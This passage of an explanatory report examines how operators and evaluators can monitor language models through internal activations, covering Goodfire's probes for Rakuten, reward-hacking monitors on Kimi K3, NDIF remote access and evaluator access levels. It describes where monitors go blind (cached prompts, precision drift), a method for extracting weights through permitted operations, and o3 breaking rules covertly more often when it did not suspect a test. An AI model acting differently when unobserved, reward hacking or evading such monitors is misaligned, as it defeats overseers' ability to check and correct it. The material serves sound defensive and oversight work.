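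For misuse that threatens everyone, this reply is convincing. But a particular customer can't judge how far to trust a flag from an error rate measured on everyone's traffic. If a detector catches 90 per cent of attacks and flags 1 per cent of harmless requests, nearly half of its flags are correct for a customer with 1 attack in 100 requests, but fewer than 1 per cent are correct for a customer with 1 in 10,000. A bank whose users rarely attempt anything malicious would need figures for its own traffic.

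The provider's advantage also disappears when the problem is specific to the bank. The bank knows whether an assistant has quoted the right repayment fee, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't. If the provider supplied an uncertainty score computed from the model's activations, which the bank doesn't get at present, bank staff could check 2,000 replies, compare the mistakes with the scores, and pick a threshold at which a person should review the answer.

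Some protections don't depend on monitoring. For agents that can take sensitive cyber actions, OpenAI advises customers to check each proposed tool call against what they have approved, have a person review high-risk changes, and block actions when no review is available. A bank could apply the same rules to payments. A limit on how much an agent can transfer works even if every detector misses the problem. If the bank wants internal readings it can calibrate itself, it needs a model whose weights it can download.

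## Rakuten and Kimi K3: probes run on open-weight models

Rakuten, a Tokyo internet company with over 44 million monthly users in Japan, runs a detector that finds personal data in messages to its AI agent. Other software can then remove the data before the messages go any further. Rakuten built the detector with Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Goodfire staff said on the podcast Latent Space that the detector was meant to keep private data from reaching outside providers. A bank that sends its customers' messages to a closed model has the same concern.

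Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) explains that the detector reads a "sidecar", a smaller model that processes the same message in parallel with the model that answers the customer. Nobody uses the text the sidecar generates. The sidecar is Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. It needs only the customer's text, so a bank could run one alongside any model, including Claude Opus 4.6. But the readings would describe how Llama processes the message, not what happens inside Opus 4.6. This doesn't matter for finding a phone number, but it would matter a great deal if the bank wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 was treating a conversation as a test.

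### From a message to a flagged phone number

The software cuts each message into passages of up to 128 tokens and runs the sidecar on each one. The passages are short because activations tend to grow larger as a text gets longer, which can make a probe less accurate. Neighbouring passages overlap by 32 tokens, so a phone number cut off at the end of one will usually appear whole in the next. The overlap increases processing by up to a third, because each full passage after the first covers only 96 new tokens.

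For each token, the software takes the activation *h* from layer 12, a list of 4,096 numbers. An SAE then converts it into features:

*z* = TopK(*Wh*)

The matrix *W* produces 32,768 numbers, eight for every number in *h*, and TopK keeps the largest ones across the passage and sets the rest to zero. A classifier uses *z* to label the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number or an email address, or as none of these. Because TopK keeps a limited number of values for the whole passage, a later token can cause an earlier token's feature to be set to zero. That does no harm when the whole message is available, but it would complicate scoring a reply as a model writes it.

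Goodfire also trained probes that skip the SAE and classify the raw activations *h* directly. Of the several kinds of classifier it tried on both inputs, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, worked best on SAE features. XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones, worked best on raw activations. Both can learn more complicated rules than the linear probes in Anthropic's cascade.

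### Training on invented customers

Rakuten did not want to train a detector on real customers' personal data, and Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's traffic, so they used messages written by a language model. Real messages varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal data, which made the distribution shift large and hard to predict.

To measure the effect, Goodfire tested the probes on synthetic messages like those in training, on a mixture that included messages made to look more like Rakuten's traffic, and on real messages. The test sets combined English and Japanese. The SAE probes kept much more of their accuracy on real messages than the raw-activation probes. Attention probes also did worse than the SAE probes on real messages, although Goodfire tried many settings and several designs.

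The comparison with an ordinary text classifier is less favourable. Goodfire fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than the sidecar, on the same task and scored each method on exact and partial matches. An exact match means the detector marked precisely the right tokens, and a partial match means it marked at least half of them as personal data of any kind. A detector that marks four tokens of an eight-token address gets a partial match, but software that deletes only the marked tokens would still pass on half the address.

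The SAE probe equalled DeBERTa on exact matches but did worse on partial ones, so it left more items mostly or entirely undetected. This counts against the probe because Rakuten's priority was to avoid missing personal data.

Goodfire's headline figure is an F1 score of 96 per cent for the SAE probe, compared with 51 per cent when it prompted the same Llama model to find the data and write out the answer. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flagged items that really are personal data, with recall *R*, the share of personal data that the detector flags:

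*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A detector with 99.2 per cent precision and 93 per cent recall has an F1 score of 96 per cent, and so does one with the two figures reversed. The first misses about nine times as much personal data as the second, so Rakuten would strongly prefer the second, but a buyer can't tell them apart from F1 alone. The jump from 51 to 96 also overstates the benefit of internal access, because the probe had training examples that the prompted model lacked. The fine-tuned DeBERTa is a fairer comparison. All these figures come from the product's vendor, and no outside group has the Rakuten messages needed to check them.

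### Whether SAE features help

Goodfire was surprised that SAE features helped at all. It cites earlier research by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, in which probes on SAE features usually did no better than probes on raw activations and sometimes generalised worse to unfamiliar data. A 2024 code-generation project had found an advantage for SAEs when training data was scarce.

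*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) also found that SAE probes outperformed raw-activation probes. Its SAE probes used max-pooling, which keeps each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, much as Google's MultiMax probe keeps the highest token score. But max-pooling can't fully explain the disagreement. According to Goodfire, the studies by Kantamneni and Smith used it too, and Goodfire's own probes label each token separately, without pooling.

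Language may partly explain the result. On data like the training set, Goodfire's SAE probes did better in Japanese and in the mixture of languages, but not in English alone. Llama 3.1 does not officially support Japanese, and most earlier comparisons used only English. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the Japanese test used a different version of Llama and an SAE with four times as many features per dimension.

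Goodfire also suggests that its smaller SAE may have helped. Larger SAEs tend to split a broad feature into narrower ones, so a classifier trained on a small dataset might learn to use a feature for phone numbers on business cards but not one for phone numbers in complaints. Bad labels may also be a factor. When Goodfire deliberately mislabelled between 1 and 50 per cent of the personal data in the training set, SAE probes generally held up better than raw-activation probes, including in English.

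Tillman and Mossing improved raw-activation probes in a different way, by adding a prompt about the property they wanted to detect so that the model's activations would be more likely to reflect it. This helped most when training data was scarce or differed from the test data, which was Rakuten's situation. Goodfire's comparison does not include a prompted probe, so the Rakuten result doesn't show that an SAE was necessary.

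It makes sense for an operator to start with a raw-activation probe and a small fine-tuned classifier, and to add SAE features if a good SAE already exists for the model. The advantage of SAE features seems to depend on the task, and training an SAE takes much more work than training a probe.

### What the sidecar costs

Goodfire says its probe costs a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1 on the same task, with comparable accuracy. Both models date from 2025, so the ratios may have changed.

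Google's probes cost almost nothing to run because Gemini has already computed the activations, but Rakuten has to run an extra eight-billion-parameter model on every message. DeBERTa would cost less, and Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings. Goodfire argues that the sidecar's cost hardly rises as an operator adds detectors. Suppose the sidecar costs 20 times as much to run as one small fine-tuned classifier. A bank that needs only a filter for personal data would be better off with the classifier. If it needs 30 detectors, for things such as complaints, signs of fraud and requests for regulated advice, 30 separate classifiers would cost 50% more than one sidecar with 30 probes.

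Adding a probe also leaves the existing ones unchanged, whereas training a shared classifier further can make it worse at its old tasks. An operator that already runs an open-weight model could attach the probes to that model and avoid paying to run the sidecar.

### Monitoring Kimi K3 on Baseten

Few operators could run the largest open-weight models themselves. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). Even at four bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined GPU memory of two servers with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each. Most businesses therefore use a hosting company. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison on ModelIndex.ai, lists 26 companies that serve the model. Any of these companies that controls its serving software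 could add probes without Moonshot's permission.

In October 2026, Goodfire's monitoring of Kimi K3 became available on Baseten, which hosts the model. The benefit to a bank using the model there depends on which monitoring results the two companies share with it.

A few weeks earlier, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) had reported a clear internal signal of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating on a task. It also reported probes that detect the signal in real time. A probe can work if the signal reliably accompanies cheating, so a monitor doesn't depend on the title's stronger claim that the model "knows" it is cheating.

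There are two pairs of figures for the Kimi K3 monitoring, both vendor claims: 94 per cent detection with 8.7 per cent false positives, and 93 per cent detection with 5.5 per cent false positives. Both pairs could come from one detector at two thresholds, since a higher threshold catches slightly less and flags fewer harmless sessions. They could also come from different test sets or different versions of the detector, in which case a buyer couldn't choose between them by changing the threshold.

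Suppose that 100 out of a million sessions are harmful, that the rates apply to whole sessions, and that each flag takes two minutes of a person's time. The table shows what would follow.

| Result | 94% detection, 8.7% false positives | 93% detection, 5.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions caught | 94 | 93 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | About 87,000 | About 55,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1 in 926 | 1 in 592 |
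| Hours to review every flag | About 2,900 | About 1,840 |

With the first pair, the monitor catches one more harmful session and flags 32,000 more harmless ones. With either version, automatically blocking flagged sessions would drive customers away, and people could not review every flag. The monitor's usefulness depends on the review that follows.

A language model could do the first review, as in the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested at Google. Suppose it confirms 90 per cent of the harmful sessions it receives and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the harmless ones. From the first pair's flags, it would pass on about 85 harmful sessions and 870 harmless ones. A person could review those in about 32 hours, and roughly one in 11 would be harmful. The model would probably do worse in practice, because the harmless sessions that a probe wrongly flags are likely to be harder than average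 for a language model to classify too.

The reviewer also needs access to the session's text. Baseten offers Kimi K3 through Microsoft's cloud with zero data retention. A probe can still score these sessions as they run, but the reviewer has to read them immediately or use the customer's own logs. A bank that chooses zero retention should therefore make sure each flag includes an identifier it can match to its records.

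The same error rates produce a much higher share of correct flags where the problem is common. If a model cheats in 10 per cent of a million training episodes, the first pair gives 94,000 correct flags and 78,300 false ones. A developer could discard the flagged episodes or withhold their reward and lose less than a tenth of the honest ones. A monitor with an 8.7 per cent false positive rate may therefore be more useful to a company that trains a model than to a bank that deploys it.

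Even on live traffic, a host could detect a large rise in harmful sessions from the total number of flags. If the share of harmful sessions rose from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent, the share of sessions flagged would rise from 8.7 to about 9.6 per cent. Over a million sessions, that change is far too large to be chance. The comparison works only if the false positive rate stays constant, and changes to the serving software or the model can alter it.

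### Capturing activations in serving software

Before training an SAE or a probe on a very large model, researchers have to collect its activations. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (2026) describes how the company did this for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model with about a trillion parameters. Goodfire wanted activations from one layer for three billion tokens, which would have taken most of a year at 100 tokens per second.

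Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source inference engine like vLLM, because it judged that SGLang would need fewer changes. An inference engine gains much of its speed by rearranging requests, which makes it harder to match activations to tokens. If three requests have 5, 3 and 4 tokens, the engine joins them into a single row of 12, and the seventh vector in the row belongs to the second token of the second request. The engine also splits long prompts into pieces that it processes in separate passes. With pieces of 8,000 tokens, the hundredth vector of the third piece belongs to token 16,100. The capture software must record which request and token each vector belongs to, because a mistake would attach labels to the wrong activations in a training set and could cause a live monitor to flag the wrong customer.

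The model was also too large for one GPU, so each of eight GPUs held a slice of every layer. Goodfire captured activations at the end of a layer, just after the GPUs had merged their results. If the software had captured them in the middle of a layer, it would have had to combine eight partial results.

Copying the data out must not delay the next computation, so the software first copies each activation to a reserved area of GPU memory, which takes little time, and adds its location to a queue. A separate process moves the activation to the computer's main memory, and another sorts it by request, compresses it and writes it to disk. A server with eight GPUs could process 14,000 tokens per second this way, so ten servers needed about six hours. The saved activations took up 33 terabytes, or about 11 kilobytes per token.

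This design suits research better than live monitoring. Goodfire already had complete texts, so the model only had to read them as prompts, which engines can process many tokens at a time. Goodfire left out support for CUDA graphs, which let a GPU replay a recorded sequence of operations, because they matter mainly when a model writes one token at a time. A monitor that scores replies has to run while the model writes, so it needs an approach like OrigaMI's, which keeps CUDA graphs and computes the score on the GPU.

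Goodfire later extended its server to steer Kimi K2 Thinking as it wrote its reasoning. In a demonstration for Latent Space, staff amplified a feature for Gen-Z slang at several layers, and the model could still use its tools. This shows that steering can run on a model of that size. An operator would also need to know how often steering works as intended and what else it changes, which a demonstration can't establish.

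### Cached prompts

Caching can prevent a probe from checking part of a conversation. When the inference engine reuses stored keys and values for the opening of a request, it doesn't recompute the activations for those tokens, so the probe can't read them. In a long exchange with a bank's assistant, everything before the customer's latest message might come from the cache.

The new tokens' activations still depend on the earlier text, so a probe may pick up some of what came before. But a probe that takes the average or maximum of all token scores will be missing most of those scores. An engineer could solve this by storing the probe's running total or highest score beside the cached keys and values. In a standard language model, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a saved score remains valid for any later request with the same opening, unless the model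 or the probe has changed.

Kimi K3 makes this harder. Only 24 of its attention layers keep separate entries for each token. The other 69 use linear attention, which compresses all the text so far into a fixed-size state and overwrites it with each new token. To resume partway through a text, the server needs a copy of the state from exactly that point. LMSYS had to build memory management for both kinds of state, and a monitor that saves its own scores would have to save them at the same points. The simplest alternative is to process the whole conversation again without a cache.

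Kimi K3 also has a component called Attention Residuals, which, as the name suggests, affects how one layer's results pass to the next. Goodfire captured activations at that point in Kimi K2 Thinking. Code that captures activations from one model may therefore need changes to work on its successor, even on the same engine.

### Precision and batch size

Two hosts can serve the same weights and still produce slightly different activations. At least two of the hosts on ModelIndex.ai list their version of Kimi K3 as fp4, a format that stores each number in four bits and so has only 16 codes, while another lists no precision. The usual fp4 format can represent 2 and 3 but nothing between them, so it rounds 2.4 to 2, although a shared scaling factor for each block of numbers reduces the error. A probe fitted to activations from a more precise copy may give different scores on the fp4 copy.

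Batch size can also change a score. GPUs round after each addition, and the order in which they add numbers can depend on how many requests they process together. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and the total then rounds to 1,010. Real rounding errors are much smaller, but they pass through dozens of layers. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K3, where each token goes to a few of many sub-networks, a tiny difference can occasionally send a token to a different sub-network and change its activation by much more.

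A clear case should keep its label despite these differences, but a session close to the threshold might not. If a bank replays a flagged conversation on its own copy of a model, it might get a score just below the threshold and conclude that the alarm was a mistake. The host should record the original score with the software version and precision that produced it. An operator that changes hosts, or whose host changes its precision, should rerun a fixed set of test conversations before relying on the old threshold.

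### Refitting after the model changes

Fine-tuning can move activations further than rounding does. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model on a narrow subject creates strong biases in its activations, strong enough for researchers to work out the subject. They did not test what happens to existing probes, but a simple calculation shows why an operator should worry. If fine-tuning adds the same vector *δ* to every activation, a linear probe's score becomes

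*w* · (*h* + *δ*) = *w* · *h* + *w* · *δ*

Every score moves by *w* · *δ*. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 5.5 per cent of them. If the scores rise by half a standard deviation, the probe will flag 13.6 per cent. If they fall by the same amount, it will flag only 1.8 per cent but will also miss more harmful sessions, so the lower rate doesn't mean the probe has improved.

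In this simple case, the operator can correct the error by moving the threshold. If fine-tuning also changes the direction that separates harmful from harmless text, the operator has to retrain the probe. A bank that fine-tunes an open model on its loan documents should therefore test its probes on labelled examples of both harmful and harmless text, because harmless traffic alone can reveal that the threshold needs to move but not that the direction has changed.

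A move to a new base model always requires refitting, but the effort depends on the tool. Fireworks AI, another host, used only 14 passages of text to fit a J-lens to Kimi K3. A J-lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the model is inclined to produce. Fireworks also fitted a separate lens to the small model Qwen3.5-9B and reported the same kinds of signals in both models on ten example prompts. This is a quick way to explore a new model, but ten examples are far too few to establish an error rate.

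Training an SAE takes far more data than training a probe. According to Goodfire, tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model, but a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions. Using SAE features is practical for Rakuten partly because its sidecar model is small.

Labeling is sometimes the most expensive part of moving a probe to a new model. Rakuten could run its synthetic messages through a new sidecar and reuse every label, because whether a message contains a phone number doesn't depend on which model reads it. Labels for reward hacking describe what the model did, and a new model may cheat in new ways, so developers would have to collect and label new transcripts before they could trust the probe.

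Rakuten avoids much of this work by using the sidecar, because the detector keeps reading the same version of Llama however often Rakuten replaces the model that answers its customers.

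## Remote access to internals through NDIF and Goodfire's Ember

Few university researchers have the hardware to run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs large open-weight models for them and lets them read and change the models' activations remotely. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern University developed the service in partnership with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The US National Science Foundation helps fund it. NDIF has no closed models, but it is a working example of an API that gives access to activations as well as text.

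Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF partly because much interpretability research still used weak models. They surveyed 184 papers and found that 60.6 per cent of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Better open models were available by then, so the team suspected that cost and engineering were part of the reason researchers weren't using them.

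### Running an experiment inside the forward pass

Researchers write experiments for NDIF with a Python library called NNsight. In one example, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in layer 16 to 10 at the last token. The model then outputs "lie" instead of "truth".

The edit takes three lines of code, and nothing runs while the researcher is writing them. In the design Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, NNsight records each operation as a node in a graph. Some connections carry values from the model to the researcher's operations, and others carry the results back. The graph can't contain loops, so a researcher can use layer 10's output to change layer 20 in the same forward pass, but not layer 20's output to change layer 10.

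NNsight sends the finished graph to NDIF as structured text. If the model is too large for one machine, each machine holding part of it receives the whole graph. The server carries out each operation when the forward pass reaches the matching point, then gathers the results. It returns the values the researcher marked with a save command and discards the rest.

Keeping the work on the server saves a lot of time. Petals, an earlier system that spreads a model across volunteers' computers, has to send activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then get them back. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the two systems were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed activations. For models of 3 billion parameters or more, NDIF was also faster than running the experiment on a dedicated cluster, because NDIF already had the model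 loaded.

The graph also makes it safer for researchers to share a model. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets its researchers run any code inside a model, so each researcher needs a separate copy. NDIF applies each user's edits to that user's run without permanently altering the model, so one copy can serve many people.

NNsight has since become less restrictive about code. In nnsight 0.8.4, released in November 2026, users write ordinary Python that runs in step with the forward pass. This is more convenient for researchers, but a host has more to check in a Python program than in a graph of known operations. NDIF's documentation has a section on a "Python Module Whitelist" for remote runs, so the server apparently limits which modules the code can use.

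### Models, users and limits

Access to NDIF is free with an API key. NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also shows OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and an image generator. Researchers can request other models, including checkpoints from partway through training. More than 100 universities and laboratories are involved in NDIF. The largest models on these lists date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind Kimi K3.

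Access to NDIF may also be limited to users based in the United States. *Remote Execution*, the documentation for lmprobe, an independent library that trains probes through NDIF, states this restriction, but NDIF's own page describes the models as open for public use. A researcher elsewhere would need to ask whether they have access.

NDIF is for research, so a bank would need its own installation to monitor live traffic. NDIF has published its server code, and the bank or a hosting company could use it to set one up for an open-weight model. Speed would be a concern, because steering one layer with NNsight more than doubled the delay between tokens in the OrigaMI tests.

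### Ember, an API for features

In December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, a more commercial form of remote access, which it called the first hosted interpretability API. Ember launched with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its customers worked with named SAE features instead of working directly with activations as NDIF users do. Goodfire's *Quickstart* shows how they could search for a feature, turn it up or down, see which features were active in their data, and save the altered model. Early users included Rakuten and two AI safety organisations, Apollo Research and Haize Labs.

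In one demonstration, Goodfire built a classifier for the tone of financial text from three features: "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". It was right 75 per cent of the time, but that figure means little unless we know how common each tone was. If 60 per cent of the texts were neutral, a classifier that always answered "neutral" would be right 60 per cent of the time.

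In another demonstration, Ember turned up the model's refusal feature only when the features indicated a jailbreak. Goodfire claimed that this made the model much harder to jailbreak without affecting performance, latency or cost. The claim about latency is doubtful, since even a single SAE slowed token generation in the OrigaMI tests.

Before the launch, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and invited safety researchers to apply for access to them. A bank's fraud team, for example, might well have wanted the features for malicious behaviour, but it would have needed Goodfire's approval.

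Ember no longer looks like a safe choice for a new product. According to API Evangelist's directory entry *Goodfire*, the company is moving its interpretability work into Silico, a platform that also covers life sciences. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* describes Silico as a research agent that costs $1,000 a month. That sounds more like a tool for people who study models than a replacement for an API that reads features on customer traffic. It is unclear whether existing Ember keys still work.

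### How much data a closed provider would have to send

A closed provider could send customers raw activations, or run their code on its servers as NDIF does. It could also host a probe trained for a particular customer and return the score, or share the score of a detector it had built for its own use. Ember combined the last two approaches, because Goodfire supplied the features and customers could build their own classifiers from them.

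These options involve very different amounts of data. Suppose a bank's assistant has a conversation of 10,000 tokens with a model whose activations contain 10,000 numbers, each stored in 2 bytes:

10,000 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 200 megabytes

The activations from one layer are about 5,000 times larger than the text of the conversation, which takes up about 40 kilobytes. A single score takes up about 4 bytes. If the bank has 20,000 such conversations a month, it would receive 4 terabytes of activations or 80 kilobytes of scores.

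A million activations for training a probe take up 20 gigabytes, and 500 million for training an SAE take up 10 terabytes. The finished linear probe has only 10,000 numbers and takes up 20 kilobytes, half the size of the conversation. It therefore makes more sense to send the probe to the activations than the other way around.

NDIF can also train the probe on the server, according to an earlier version of the paper by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues. A "session" keeps values from one forward pass available for the next, so a researcher can train on many examples without downloading their activations. A bank would need a much simpler interface, such as lmprobe, where a user supplies one list of prompts that have a property and another of prompts that don't, and chooses which layers to read. The bank could supply replies that misquote loan terms and replies that get them right.

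### The debate over Tinker

In 2025, Thinking Machines released Tinker, an API for fine-tuning open-weight models. Customers control the training but can't run their own code on the machines that hold the weights. Researchers discussed online whether a similar API could also provide hooks for reading and changing activations, which would let people train probes on the most capable models without having the weights.

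One objection was that every new function makes an API more complicated, and two functions that are safe separately might be unsafe together. Another was that the server might have to pause in the middle of a forward pass while the customer's computer computed a change to the activations. If each token required a 50-millisecond round trip, a 1,000-token reply would take an extra 50 seconds, and other customers' requests in the same batch might have to wait too.

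Supporters answered that NNsight avoids the delay by running the customer's operations on the server. They also argued that most current interpretability research only reads or changes the vectors that pass between layers, which takes a few simple operations and leaves little room for malicious code. This only partly addresses the security concern. A commenter who thought the approach could be workable conceded that accepting any customer code at all makes a server much easier to attack, so the access might not be worth the risk. One participant who favoured giving customers access to activations also thought that those who collected enough activations might be able to work out some of the weights.

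### How permitted operations can reveal weights

Customer code could expose the weights much more directly, even if every operation were on an approved list. Many parts of a language model multiply their input by a matrix of weights. If the matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 5), a customer who replaces the input with (1, 0) gets the output (3, 2), which is its first column. The input (0, 1) gives the second column.

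NNsight lets users replace a component's input and save its output, which is all this attack requires. An attacker could get a whole matrix with 10,000 columns in a single request by sending a prompt of 10,000 tokens and putting the 1 in a different position in each token's input.

NDIF doesn't need to stop users from copying weights, because anyone can already download the weights of its models. Its protections are meant to stop users from interfering with each other's work. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt their system and still keep their weights secret, but a company would have to add strict limits on what the server returns. If a weight matrix takes up 200 megabytes and each request can return only 4 bytes, copying the matrix would take 50 million requests. A limit that tight would also prevent much of the research that customers would want to run code for.

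Hosted probes have a milder version of the same weakness. If a customer sets one of a linear probe's weights to 1 and the others to 0, the score is one of the activation's numbers. With 10,000 such probes, the customer could reconstruct the activation. The provider could prevent this by training the probes itself on the customer's labelled examples, limiting the number of probes per customer, and rounding the scores.

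### Comparing the four designs

Customers also need protection from each other. A server that processes several customers' requests together must give each customer's code access only to that customer's part of the batch. NNsight does this for prompts that one user runs together, but a provider would have to enforce the separation against users trying to bypass it. With a hosted probe, the provider writes all the code, so the main risk is sending a score to the wrong customer. That would leak much less than sending another customer's activations, which can reveal the text of a conversation.

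Customer code also needs the least predictable amount of compute to serve, because one customer might add two vectors and another might train a network. When several GPUs share a layer, NNsight's version for vLLM may have to collect the slices, run the customer's code on every GPU and split the result again. A linear probe needs very little compute, and the compute per request wouldn't rise if 500 customers had their own probes, since each request would use only one.

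| Design | Data returned per conversation | Security of the weights | Privacy between customers | Serving cost | Use to a bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 200 MB per layer | Poor, since they help a competitor copy the model | A routing mistake could reveal conversations | High, mostly for transfer and storage | Can train any detector, but can't steer |
| Customer code | Anything from a few bytes to gigabytes | Poor without strict limits on results | Needs strong isolation within each batch | Unpredictable | Can train detectors, steer and run experiments |
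| Customer's hosted probe | A few bytes | Good if the provider trains the probe and limits its use | A routing mistake could reveal a score | Very low once trained | Can detect problems the bank has labelled |
| Provider's own score | A few bytes | Good | A routing mistake could reveal a score | Almost none if the detector already runs | Limited to what the provider looks for |

For a bank, the hosted probe looks like the best of these options. The bank knows which replies misquoted its loan terms, and the provider has the activations. The bank would have to share its labelled examples with the provider, but it already sends the provider its customers' conversations. It might also have to label new examples for each new model.

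The probe still has to be better than a text classifier, which the bank can run on its own logs without anyone's permission. The probe also would not help with a problem that nobody at the bank had noticed. A researcher looking for unknown problems needs something closer to NDIF. A provider could offer that more safely to people it has vetted, on a separate copy of the model, than on the servers that handle customer requests.

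Sharing the provider's own score would be the easiest option to introduce. It works for a general property such as uncertainty, which many customers care about, but not for misuse, because visible scores would help attackers.

No provider of a leading closed model appears to offer ordinary customers raw activations, code execution inside the model or hosted probes. The endpoint OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 red-teamers comes closest to sharing a provider's own readings, but it returned labels, and only four organisations had access. Goodfire's monitoring on Baseten is available commercially, but it is for an open-weight model.

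### Checking that a promised monitor ran

A bank that paid for a hosted probe would receive a number with each reply but couldn't directly check how the provider produced it. The provider might have skipped the probe when its servers were busy, or used an older version.

The simplest check is to mix test messages into ordinary traffic. The bank would include conversations it had already labelled and see whether their scores were as expected. If the provider skipped the probe on 10 per cent of requests and returned a meaningless score instead, each test would have a 10 per cent chance of landing on one of them. The chance that at least one of 30 tests did so would be

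1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent

In practice the bank would need more tests, because even a working probe makes mistakes and a meaningless score can look right by chance. The tests also have to look like real traffic, or the provider could treat them differently. This method works for loan terms but not for weapons or cyberattacks, because test messages on those subjects could get the bank's account suspended. It also can't distinguish a probe from a text classifier that gives similar scores. That may not matter if the bank only wants to catch wrong loan terms, but it would if the bank wanted to know something the text doesn't show.

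An independent auditor could check more. The provider would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, the probe and the threshold, which would commit it to those versions without revealing them. It would also record the score for every request. The auditor would later choose some requests at random, rerun them on the committed model, and compare the scores, allowing for small differences that batch size and precision can cause. The provider would have to give the auditor access to the model, and someone would have to keep the conversations until the audit.

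Some processors, including recent data-centre GPUs, can provide evidence without a rerun by signing a statement about the software that a protected machine has loaded. If a reviewer the bank trusts had confirmed that this software sends every request through the probe, the bank could check the signature before sending any data. The bank would then be relying on the chip's manufacturer and the reviewer as well as the provider, and the signature wouldn't show that the probe was accurate.

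In principle, a provider could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. Proving the probe's own calculation would take fairly little computation, because a linear probe does so little arithmetic. But the provider could run the probe correctly on an invented activation, so the proof would also have to show that the activation came from running the committed model on the bank's conversation. It would then have to cover billions of multiplications for every token. Generating such a proof takes far more computation than running the model, which makes it impractical for every reply from a large model.

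## Access for outside evaluators and regulators

A bank that can't inspect a closed model may have to rely on the findings of someone who can. Providers already let a few outside organisations test models before release, and the European Commission can legally demand access. Most outside testing still relies on prompts and replies, often with little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

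### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, checkpoints, a version without safety training, chains of thought, safety classifiers on or off | System prompt, tools, sensitive topics in the training data, design and performance of safeguards, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
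| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Settings used in deployment, detailed descriptions of internal tests | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, logits, fine-tuning with a custom training objective, the classifiers themselves | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

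At AL1, evaluators will probably find only obvious weaknesses, because they can try just a tiny share of possible prompts. The provider reveals little about how the model works, but a malicious evaluator could still misuse the version without safety training.

AL2 makes rare behaviour easier to measure. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing it, but one who can read its log-probability needs only one query. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. However, the provider risks revealing details such as the model's hidden size, and a leak of the evaluators' methods for getting round the model's safeguards would help attackers.

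At AL3, evaluators can search activations for signs of lying or deliberate underperformance, and alter them to provoke failures. On open models, such methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed. They also carry the greatest risk that someone will reconstruct part of the model.

An evaluator therefore needs AL3 access to run a probe. The paper's broader classification puts read-only access to some activations in its middle "grey-box" category, but the list for AL2 omits it. OpenAI's endpoint for its GPT-5.6 red-teamers returned classifier labels, which are one item on the AL2 list.

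Charnock and colleagues think today's companies could readily provide AL2 access. In January 2026, they wrote that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. They relied on public information, so they could have missed a private arrangement.

### Apollo's argument for white-box access

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants evaluators to get access to activations much sooner. Its argument in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) begins with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use.

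In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

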